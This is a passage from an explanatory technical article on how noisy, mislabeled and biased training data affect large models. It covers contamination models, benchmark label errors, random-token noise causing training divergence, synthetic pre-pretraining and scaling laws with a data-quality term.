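# Noisy and biased training data in large models, and whether multimodal fusion and GAN-generated data can offset them

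## What noise, bias and accuracy mean for large models

Large models, such as the language models behind chatbots and the systems that describe or generate pictures, are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). They learn almost everything they can do from examples, and those examples have flaws. Web text contains garbled passages and falsehoods, people mislabel pictures, and some languages and groups of people appear far more often than others. Some of these flaws lower a model's accuracy badly and others hardly at all, depending largely on whether the errors have a pattern.

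Cleaning the data is slow at this scale, so researchers also look for ways to offset the flaws that remain. *Multimodal fusion* combines two or more kinds of input (modalities), such as a camera image and a depth reading, into one prediction. Researchers expect it to help because a problem that corrupts one input often leaves the other intact. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a generator to make samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Researchers hope to use it to cheaply produce extra examples of whatever the real data lacks.

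### Two stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. In a language model, software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next token, and training nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. The quantity that training pushes down is the prediction loss, or cross-entropy loss:

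$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token $x_t$. A token the model rated 50% likely adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it rated 1% likely adds 4.61. Many researchers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$ and carries the same information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes this stage as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

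The formula does not account for whether the text is true. If a web page gives the wrong year for a battle, the model is trained to predict that year, and a garbled token from a bad scan counts as much as a token from a textbook.

Post-training comes next and uses chosen examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the good ones. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants in the reinforcement-learning stage. Post-training also introduces flaws when sample answers are wrong or wrong answers are rewarded.

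### Loss and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It depends only on the model's chosen answer, whereas loss also depends on how confident the model was. If one spam filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, they are equally accurate on that message, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

Noise in training labels can raise a model's loss without lowering its accuracy, up to a point. Suppose a model learns from yes/no questions, and 20% of the training answers have been flipped at random. Given enough examples, the model learns to give the right answer a probability of about 0.8. Its loss on clean questions is then 0.22 when it could have been near zero, but it still picks the right answer every time. If more than half the answers are flipped, accuracy drops suddenly because the model picks the wrong answer every time.

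Accuracy usually improves as loss falls during pretraining. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data, and found that all the runs fell on one curve when benchmark performance was plotted against loss. For tasks too hard for small models, it scored the probability of the correct response instead of whether the answer was right. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracy on a single task varied considerably between saved versions of a model, especially for small models, while loss-type scores and averages over tasks were steadier.

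A lower pretraining loss does not always lead to better performance after fine-tuning. The experiments in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. One version of a small model finished pretraining with a loss of 2.7064 and did noticeably better on reasoning problems after fine-tuning than a version that finished with 2.6088.

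Post-training weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability much further. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's published loss figures come from a fixed dataset drawn from the company's own code, as Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and a model's skill at predicting code is at best indirect evidence of its skill in, say, Swahili. An experiment that measures how much noisy text raises pretraining loss therefore doesn't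 show what the finished assistant gets wrong as a result.

### Four kinds of flaw

*Random noise* is error with no pattern. For example, a cashier who types prices by hand sometimes hits a wrong key, making the price too high about as often as too low.

*Label noise* is a wrong answer or category attached to an otherwise sound example, such as a clear photo of a wolf labeled "husky".

*Systematic error* repeats in the same direction. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy does so every morning.

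*Sampling bias* means that the data covers some groups, subjects or situations far more than others. A survey that calls landlines on weekday mornings reaches many pensioners and few people at work, so its sample is biased even if every answer is true.

The scale shows why the pattern matters so much. If someone averages $n$ readings, each with a constant offset $b$ and a random wobble of typical size $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average is

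$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If a scale has a constant offset of 2 kg and a random error of 1 kg, averaging a hundred readings reduces the random error to 0.1 kg but leaves the offset at 2 kg. Training a large model is much more complicated than averaging, but more data of the same kind still reduces the effect of noise and not that of bias.

Label noise can be random or systematic. A tired annotator's stray clicks are close to random, while an instruction sheet that confuses two breeds of dog produces the same mistake thousands of times. For *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract measurements of optical materials from published papers. They report that text recognition misread digits, and that the model attached values to the wrong material or occasionally invented one. In one check against values that people had read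 by hand, nearly half of the false entries were correct numbers in the wrong place, which is almost pure label noise. They also note that later papers copy errors from earlier ones, which can make a random error systematic. Once fifty papers have copied a mistake, it looks like a consensus, and averaging over papers no longer removes it. Their data is about crystals, but people copy each other on the web as well.

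### The contamination model

Statisticians have a standard way to write down a partly corrupted dataset, which goes back to Peter Huber in 1964:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\eta)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \eta\,P_{\text{corrupt}}$$

$P_{\text{clean}}$ is the distribution the examples should come from, $P_{\text{corrupt}}$ is whatever distribution the bad ones come from, and the noise fraction $\eta$ is the share of bad ones. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes a model in which each example independently comes from the corrupt source with probability $\eta$ and from the clean source otherwise. With a million examples and $\eta = 0.05$, that gives about 50,000 bad examples, plus or minus a couple of hundred. A variant discussed in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) fixes the number of bad examples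 in advance, which removes that fluctuation and changes little else.

The model allows any $P_{\text{corrupt}}$, and the kinds of error differ mainly in this distribution. For random noise, it is spread thinly over many sorts of errors. For label noise, it keeps the inputs and changes the answers. For systematic error, it is concentrated on a few particular mistakes, and the overall $\eta$ can then be very misleading. If a corpus of a million statements has a thousand about the birthplace of a minor painter, and 700 of those name the same wrong town, these errors contribute only 0.0007 to $\eta$. But the corpus is 70% wrong on that question, and a model that predicts the corpus well will name the wrong town.

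The fraction $\eta$ is a natural measure of the other three flaws but a poor measure of sampling bias. Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, and a dataset takes 80% of its examples from them. To write this as contamination, let $P_{\text{corrupt}}$ contain only city people. The rural share is then $(1-\eta)\times 0.5 = 0.2$, which gives $\eta = 0.6$. This would make 60% of the data corrupt, even though none of the examples is false.

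### Flawed training data and corrupted inputs

"Noise" can mean either flaws in the data a model learns from or damage to the inputs a trained model receives. A smudged camera lens on one car corrupts that car's images until someone cleans the lens, whereas wrong labels in the training data change the model's parameters and so affect every car that runs the model.

Evidence about noisy test data doesn't automatically apply to noisy training data. If researchers blur the test photos and a model's accuracy falls by ten points, they have learned how well it handles blur, but very little about how training on blurry photos would have affected it. Training on some blurry photos may even make a model better at handling them, which is why developers often add such damage to training data on purpose.

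The two proposed remedies also apply at different stages. GAN-generated examples change the training set and can't repair a smudged image that the model receives later. Fusion is most obviously useful for corrupted inputs, because a second sensor can fill in for a damaged one. Whether it also compensates for flawed training data is a separate question.

### Wrong answers in the test set

To measure accuracy one needs a test set with correct answers, and test sets contain label noise as well. If a share $\rho$ of the test items has a wrong answer key, then

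$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,r,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the sound items and $r$ is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. A perfect model has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, and scores $1-\rho$. Any extra credit on the bad items goes to models that share the key's mistakes.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) is the best-known early count of label errors. Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Despite the title, the models kept their relative rankings once the errors were gone.

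That 3.3% was a lower bound, and a recent audit suggests that the true figure can be much higher. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports on a review of a benchmark of scanned document pages, which took seven annotators about two years. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Northcutt and colleagues' flagging method gave an estimate of 2% to 6% for the same pages and caught at most 23% of the wrong labels. The method relies on a model trained on the same labels it checks, so it tends to miss mistakes that the model has learned.

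The problem is worse in current benchmarks for language models. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions widely used to compare leading models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question and found only 668 valid without changes. They corrected another 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. On the revised version, the models' accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions that originally had errors in their wording or answer.

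The seven models with full scores listed kept their order, but the gaps narrowed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 falling from about seven points to about five. The order changed on the corrected questions alone, where GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and overtook Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 20% to 50%. Frontier models helped with the checking, so the new answers may lean somewhat towards those such models already give.

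Audits of other leading benchmarks have also found many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the research group fixed errors in 42% of the problems in its benchmark of very hard mathematics in June 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 programming tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

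The 59.4% figure describes tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it shouldn't be applied to the rest. Models fail both hard items and faulty ones, so failure alone doesn't distinguish them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows the same problem in image benchmarks, where collecting the pictures that models get wrong also collects mislabeled ones.

Some flaws raise scores. OpenAI's auditors found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 programming tasks they judged almost impossible to get right from the description alone. The original fixes were public, and every leading model they tested could reproduce some of the fixes or task details from its training data. The term $r$ can show a similar effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and found one that agreed with wrong benchmark labels 78% of the time,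 compared with 38% for its peers. On a test with 6% wrong labels, this difference alone would add 2.4 points to its score relative to theirs.

Errors of this size can easily hide the benefit of a remedy. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), a model acting as reviewer confirmed 191 wrong labels among some 8,500 test pairs of chatbot answers, which were labelled with human preferences. Repairing the training data raised accuracy on the original test from 68.45% to 68.96%. Repairing the test labels, without changing the model, raised it to 69.18%.

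## Random noise in pretraining text

Garbled text is the easiest flaw to study under controlled conditions, because researchers can make it themselves. They add random tokens to a clean corpus until these make up a chosen fraction η, train a model on the result, and compare its performance on clean text with that of a model trained without the noise. On the web, garbled text appears when a crawler decodes a page with the wrong character set, when abandoned sites fill up with junk, or when pages list long strings of hash codes. Small language models tolerate a lot of gibberish with little loss in performance, but some kinds can make training fail completely.

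### Gibberish in separate sequences

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained five copies of the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. One copy was trained only on OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Three others were trained on the same text plus 1%, 5% or 20% gibberish. To imitate badly decoded pages, they drew tokens at random from GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They made about a hundred of these more frequent, because some tokens were also more common in the real gibberish they had looked at. They put all the noise at the end of the dataset, so almost every training sequence was either entirely real text or entirely gibberish.

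With 5% noise, loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. Longer training kept lowering the loss in every case. Part of the increase arises because a model that spends a fifth of its steps on noise trains on less real text in the same time. When Ru and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of steps on clean text, the gap narrowed. Judging by their batch sizes, the runs went through the corpus about 25 times, so a noisy model mostly missed repeats of pages it had already seen, which matters much less than missing new ones. A 774-million-parameter version with 5% noise behaved similarly, with a loss of 2.83 after 100,000 steps, against 2.82 without noise.

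Ru and colleagues explain this with Huber's contamination model and one extra assumption, that no sequence from the gibberish ever occurs in real text and vice versa. The training loss then splits into two separate parts:

$$L_{\text{train}} = (1-\eta)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \eta\,L_{\text{noise}}$$

A model can usually distinguish English from gibberish within a few tokens, and the right predictions for gibberish don't change the right predictions for English, so the noise would do no harm if the model had unlimited capacity.

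A real model has a fixed number of parameters, so it could lose some skill on real text by getting better at gibberish. Take a model trained only on clean text, and let $p_c = e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}$ be the typical probability it gives to the correct next token in real text, and $p_n = e^{-L_{\text{noise}}}$ the same for noise. Suppose that giving up a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $p_c$ raises $p_n$ by $\varepsilon/\lambda$. The training loss then changes by about

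$$(1-\eta)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{p_c} \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda\, p_n},$$

so the trade lowers the training loss only if

$$\lambda < \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{p_c}{p_n}.$$

With a clean loss of 2.9, $p_c$ is about 0.055. If the noise tokens come evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, $p_n$ is at best about 0.00002. At η = 0.05, the right-hand side is then about 145. If λ is larger than that, the best model for the noisy data is also the best model for the clean data. λ should be very large for purely random tokens, because a model can't improve on them once it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Ru and colleagues show that even when λ is below this threshold, but not too small, $\varepsilon$ can't exceed a small multiple of $\eta p_c - (1-\eta)\lambda p_n$.

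This is a weak prediction because Ru and colleagues measured λ on their own trained models, and their lower bound for λ includes the increase in clean loss that the theory should explain. The argument also concerns the best possible model and, as they acknowledge, doesn't address how training reaches it.

Ru and colleagues also tested whether noise does less harm when it is easier to predict. It should, because easier noise has a higher $p_n$, which makes the condition harder to meet. They trained the fifth model with 5% noise whose token numbers followed a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around the middle of the vocabulary list, which put about 95% of the noise on some 2,000 tokens. As expected, its loss on clean text was lower than that of the model with 5% uniform noise. Surprisingly, models trained with noise had lower loss on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles than the model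 trained without it. They suggest that noise may make a model more robust, but leave the question open.

### Effects on accuracy

The paper's abstract warns that random noise may also hurt performance on later tasks, and its text mentions a 1.5% drop in accuracy. The detailed results support this only for Gaussian noise, and only with one type of classifier. Ru and colleagues froze each pretrained model and trained a small classifier on its internal features. They did this for four tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on customer reviews, and one on sorting newsgroup posts by topic. They tried both a linear classifier, which just takes a weighted sum of the features, and a small two-layer network. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

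| Pretraining data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% uniform noise | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% uniform noise | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% uniform noise | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% Gaussian noise | 69.78 | 71.08 |

Uniform noise made no visible difference, even at 20%. The Gaussian model lost 1.4 points with the linear classifier and nothing with the two-layer network, so its features probably still held the relevant information in a form the linear classifier couldn't extract. Most of the drop came from one task, the fine-grained film-review ratings, where accuracy fell from 49.2% to 46.2%. On newsgroup topics, the Gaussian model did slightly better than the clean one. Each row comes from a single pretraining run, so the 1.4-point gap could easily be random variation between runs.

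The Gaussian model had a lower loss on clean text than the model with the same amount of uniform noise, yet only the Gaussian model lost accuracy. As a repair, Ru and colleagues propose adding small random disturbances to the features while the classifier trains, and penalizing the classifier if these change its training updates. With this method, the Gaussian model's linear accuracy rose to 70.67%, but the clean model's rose to 71.85%, so the gap only shrank from 1.4 to 1.2 points. The method seems to help classifiers in general but do little to offset the noise.

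### When noise makes training fail

All of these models finished training normally. In larger runs, the loss sometimes rises and never comes back down, a failure called divergence. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested whether noise can cause it. They trained models of about 0.5 to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the data mixture for Meta's Llama 4 models, with random tokens added. Two runs with identical settings can end differently, so they repeated each setting with 20 random seeds, which vary the model's initial parameters. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps, which excludes brief spikes. On clean data, none of the 20 runs diverged at any model size.

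Much real junk uses only a few distinct tokens. A hash code, for example, contains only digits and a handful of letters. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the number of tokens from which they drew the noise, from five to the full 200,000. In a 540-million-parameter model with η = 0.55, smaller noise vocabularies made divergence much more likely. The choice of the five tokens hardly mattered, as divergence rates were similar for tokens that never appeared in the clean data and tokens that appeared about 12 million times each.

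Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of adding the noise. Overwriting replaces each original token with a noise token with probability η, while inserting keeps all the original tokens and puts noise between them. Inserting caused more divergence, but they don't explain why. One possibility is that a model can still lower its loss on the intact sentence by attending past the noise to earlier words, which puts more strain on its attention mechanism.

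Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers. Making a 10-layer model four times as wide had little effect, although it grew from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters. Going from 5 to 35 layers at a fixed width made training much less stable. With only 5% noise, the 35-layer model, which has 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in 3 of 20 runs, compared with none on clean data. This would be weak evidence alone, but it fits the trend across depths and noise levels. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters.

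A learning rate that is too high also causes divergence. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and an engineer whose run has failed needs to know whether to lower it or clean the data. Zhang and colleagues found a way to tell, using the attention logits. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, these are scores for how much one token should draw on another:

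$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers computed from the current token (its query), and $k_j$ is a list of the same length computed from an earlier token (its key). The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far larger than the others, almost all the weight goes to one token, and training becomes unstable.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, when the earliest divergences began. With high learning rates, runs diverged only in settings where this number exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits stayed below 4,000 even at noise levels where all 20 runs diverged. A failed run with a largest logit between the two thresholds therefore probably failed because of its data. High learning rates also inflated the models' parameter values,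 but more noise didn't. The same thresholds held for models of 540 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but they probably don't carry over to other training setups. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on learning rates put the threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of a longer schedule.

When cleaning isn't feasible, their remedy is QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys before multiplying them and so keeps the logits from growing without limit. With it, no run diverged, even at 70% noise, where all 20 had failed without it. This is good evidence that runaway logits help cause the failure. But preventing divergence doesn't make the noise harmless. Among the runs that survived without QK-layernorm, loss on the clean tokens increased with η, and clean data gave the best result.

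### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of noise. Ru and colleagues drew their noise from almost the whole vocabulary, which was the type least likely to cause divergence in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Ru and colleagues' 124-million-parameter models also had only 12 layers and at most 20% noise. Zhang and colleagues' 10-layer, 540-million-parameter model didn't diverge in any run at 30% noise, even with the worst type. Ru and colleagues' 774-million-parameter model was deeper but had only 5% noise. At that level, 85% of the runs with Zhang and colleagues' 35-layer model didn't diverge, even with the worst type. So the newer results don't imply that Ru and colleagues' runs should have failed.

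The placement of the noise probably matters too. If noise can appear between any two words, a model has to reserve about a share η of its probability for it at every position. The correct next word then gets about $(1-\eta)$ times the probability it would otherwise have, which adds $-\ln(1-\eta)$ to the loss, or 0.05 at 5% noise and 0.22 at 20%. A model can avoid this extra loss when the gibberish sits in its own sequences, and Ru and colleagues' 1% increase at 20% noise amounts to only about 0.03. The reserved probability doesn't change the ranking of the real words, so it should affect loss more than accuracy.

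Ru and colleagues' theory implies that easily predicted noise does less harm, but Zhang and colleagues found that very predictable noise, drawn from only five tokens, destabilized training the most. These results seem to conflict but can both be right, because the theory describes the best model for the data, while divergence happens during training, before the model reaches that optimum.

Repetitive text, an extreme case of a small vocabulary though not strictly random, has caused similar trouble in training real models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes many long repeated sequences in batches where the loss or the gradients suddenly jumped. However, a sequence that caused a spike in a larger model might not cause one in a smaller model, or might stop causing one after the data was reshuffled. The developers removed documents in which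 a pattern of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and had training skip any such passages that were left, which reduced the spikes but did not end them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to data with very little variety, such as one token filling an entire sequence.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next failure by a few steps. Bad data can trigger a failure in a model that is already unstable, and removing the data then solves only part of the problem.

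### Training on synthetic sequences first

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the model's starting weights instead of cleaning the data or adding QK-layernorm to the architecture. They first trained a 160-million-parameter model for 500 steps on artificial sequences generated by 1,000 small recurrent neural networks with random, untrained parameters. These networks produce tokens one at a time and keep a running internal state, so their output looks like noise but contains long-range patterns. The researchers then pretrained the model for 10,000 steps on web text in which they had replaced a share η of the sequences with uniform random tokens.

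As a control, they gave another set of models the same 500 extra steps on clean web text. The loss on clean text at the end, averaged over three seeds, was:

| Noise fraction η | No extra stage | Clean text first | Synthetic sequences first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.613 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.635 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.703 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.786 | 3.761 |

The synthetic stage lowered the loss by 0.031 at 10% noise, 0.038 at 30% and 0.057 at 50%. But it also lowered the loss by 0.024 with no noise, so much of the gain is a general improvement. The increase in each model's loss as noise is added is a fairer measure of robustness. Going from clean data to 50% noise raised the ordinary model's loss by 0.191 and the pre-pre-trained model's by 0.158, about a sixth less. At 10% noise, the extra clean text achieved about three quarters of the synthetic stage's gain.

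When Guo and colleagues doubled pretraining to 20,000 steps, the gain at 50% noise shrank from 0.057 to 0.031. After 20,000 steps with half noise, the ordinary model had trained on about as much real text as the clean model had after 10,000, and its loss was 3.656, against 3.627 for the clean model. The learning-rate schedules differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the harm from this kind of noise seems to come from displacing real text. Effective sample size, the number of clean examples that would train a model as well as the flawed dataset does, is based on the same reasoning.

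The gains were larger, at 0.10 to 0.15, in a 1-billion-parameter model with 0% to 15% noise. After the synthetic stage, that model needed up to 49% less natural text to match the ordinary model's final loss. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, rose from 61.6% to 63.2% at 15% noise and by about as much without noise, from 62.7% to 64.2%, which again suggests a general head start.

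Guo and colleagues also found that in ordinary models, corrupted tokens attended more and more to earlier corrupted tokens as training went on, as if the noise contained something worth predicting. Models with the synthetic stage started with more of this attention but lost it within the first 2,000 steps. The synthetic stage therefore changes what a model learns once it encounters noise, rather than teaching it to ignore noise in advance.

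Other work on clean data gives reasons for caution. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested different synthetic sequences and never found them to beat using the same computing power on natural text. They reproduced an earlier result in which a synthetic stage improved perplexity by 5.4%, then changed only the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. The ordinary model improved by 9.0%, and the synthetic stage's advantage disappeared. When added to a fixed amount of text, the synthetic stage still helped at 50 to 100 million tokens, but with the best starting values it no longer helped at 1 billion. In their runs, Guo and colleagues used roughly 0.7 to 1.6 billion tokens and didn't vary the starting values. They also ran the two stages as separate training runs, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart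 puts a clean-text control at a disadvantage.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found that a short first stage of training on sequences of interleaved brackets had lasting benefits on clean data. It raised average benchmark scores by about 1 point in 3-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and by 0.6 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. They link the gains to better retrieval of information from earlier in a text. Neither group added noise or used recurrent-network sequences, so it is unclear whether the advantage Guo and colleagues found on noisy data would persist with better starting values or much longer training.

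Guo and colleagues also tried the method on naturally noisy text. They had a separate language model score 3 million documents from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, by how hard they were to predict. They treated the easiest third as clean and the hardest third as noisy, and kept about 660 million tokens of each. The noisy part included a directory of bank branches mixed with loan advertising, and boilerplate from a site for booking event venues. The synthetic stage lowered the loss on both parts, and by more on the noisy one. However, little of this text is gibberish, and a good document on an unusual subject can also be hard to predict. They report only loss for this test, so it is unclear whether accuracy also improved.

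## Data quality in scaling laws and the value of cleaning

An engineer with a noisy corpus can clean it, collect more text or train on it as it is. To compare these options, it is more useful to express the damage from noise as lost data, using the effective sample size, $D_{\text{eff}}$, than as a rise in loss, because the same noise raises loss by very different amounts in small and large runs. If a million noisy examples are worth only 400,000 clean ones, cleaning them all perfectly would help as much as collecting another 1.5 million of the same quality.

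### Labels flipped at random

The classical result concerns yes/no labels, where random errors reverse each label with probability η. Take a classification rule with a true error rate of $R$. It disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability $(1-\eta)R$, or because the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability $\eta(1-R)$. The measured disagreement is the sum:

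$$R_{\text{noisy}} = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces this formula to 1988 work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. If η is below one half, a better rule still disagrees with the noisy labels less often than a worse one. A learner can therefore pick the rule that fits the noisy labels best without knowing which labels are wrong.

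The noise does shrink the gaps between rules, by a factor of $1-2\eta$. With η = 0.2, two rules with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the noisy labels 23% and 26% of the time, so a gap of 5 points becomes 3. Random fluctuation in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap that is 0.6 times as wide takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many examples. This gives

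$$D_{\text{eff}} = D(1-2\eta)^2$$

| Noise fraction η | Share of the data's value left |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 4% |

The full theorem gives a number of examples that is certain to be enough. To choose among $|H|$ candidate rules, one of them perfect, and end up with an error rate below ε with probability at least $1-\delta$, it suffices to have

$$D \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

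With a million candidate rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 15,300 clean examples, or 42,500 examples with 20% of the labels flipped. Diochnos also explains how to estimate η from the noisy data. A perfect rule has $R = 0$, so it disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η. With enough data, the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates comes close to η.

The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, so a clever method might in principle need less. But *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (Van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proves that no learning algorithm can avoid a penalty of at least a factor of $1-2\eta$. At η = 0.2, the data keeps at most 60% of its value, however it is used. The paper also shows that this kind of noise doesn't change the rate of learning. In the usual case, error still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, but with a larger constant.

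The penalty is smaller when there are more possible answers, because random errors are spread over many wrong answers instead of all falling on one, as they do with flipped yes/no labels. For three classes, van Rooyen and Williamson's limit is $1-1.5\eta$, and the same calculation for $k$ classes gives $1-\eta k/(k-1)$. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the limit is almost exactly $1-\eta$.

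Their practical aim was to help people decide which data to buy, and their rule is to spend first on the source that gives the most effective examples per dollar. Suppose a careful label costs 10 cents and a hurried one, wrong 20% of the time, costs 3 cents. A dollar buys 10 careful labels or 33 hurried ones, and by the classical formula the 33 are worth about 12 careful ones. If the hurried labels are wrong 30% of the time, they are worth only about 5.

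### A scaling law with a quality term

Large models need a version of this idea that also accounts for their size. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss for a model and dataset of a given size. The best-known one, often called the Chinchilla law, comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 language models. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to it:

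$$L = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b\,Q^g} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on test text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $Q$ is the data quality, from 0 to 1, which in the simplest case is $1-\eta$. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited clean data. $A$ and $B$ scale the losses from limited model size and limited data. The exponents $a$, $b$ and $g$ set how quickly loss falls as model size, data and quality increase. With clean data, $Q = 1$ and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. In one published version of that law, $b$ is 0.28, so doubling the data shrinks the data term by only about 18%.

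Subramanyam and colleagues fitted $B$, $b$, $g$ and $E$ on two tasks. For language modelling, they trained a small eight-layer network on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text. For translation, they trained a model with about 133 million parameters on 500,000, 1 million or 2 million pairs of English and German sentences. They corrupted 0%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the samples, so $Q$ ranged from 1 down to 0.5. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs per task.

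A corrupted sample kept about half of its tokens. Random tokens from the vocabulary replaced the other half in the language-modelling data, and blank padding tokens replaced it in the translation data. At $Q$ = 0.5, about a quarter of all tokens were therefore wrong or missing.

The fits gave these values:

| Task | $b$ | $g$ | $g/b$ | Value left at $Q$ = 0.75 | Value left at $Q$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
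| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 75% | 50% |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 82% | 62% |

For language modelling with 1 billion clean tokens, the fitted data term is about 0.39. Lowering $Q$ to 0.75 multiplies this term by $0.75^{-0.401}$, or 1.12, which adds about 0.05 to the loss. Lowering $Q$ to 0.5 multiplies it by 1.32 and adds about 0.13. The measured losses rise by similar amounts, from 3.824 on clean data to 3.878 at $Q$ = 0.75 and 3.953 at $Q$ = 0.5.

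The last three columns of the table follow from rearranging the data term:

$$\frac{B}{D^b\,Q^g} = \frac{B}{\left(D\,Q^{g/b}\right)^b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,Q^{g/b}$$

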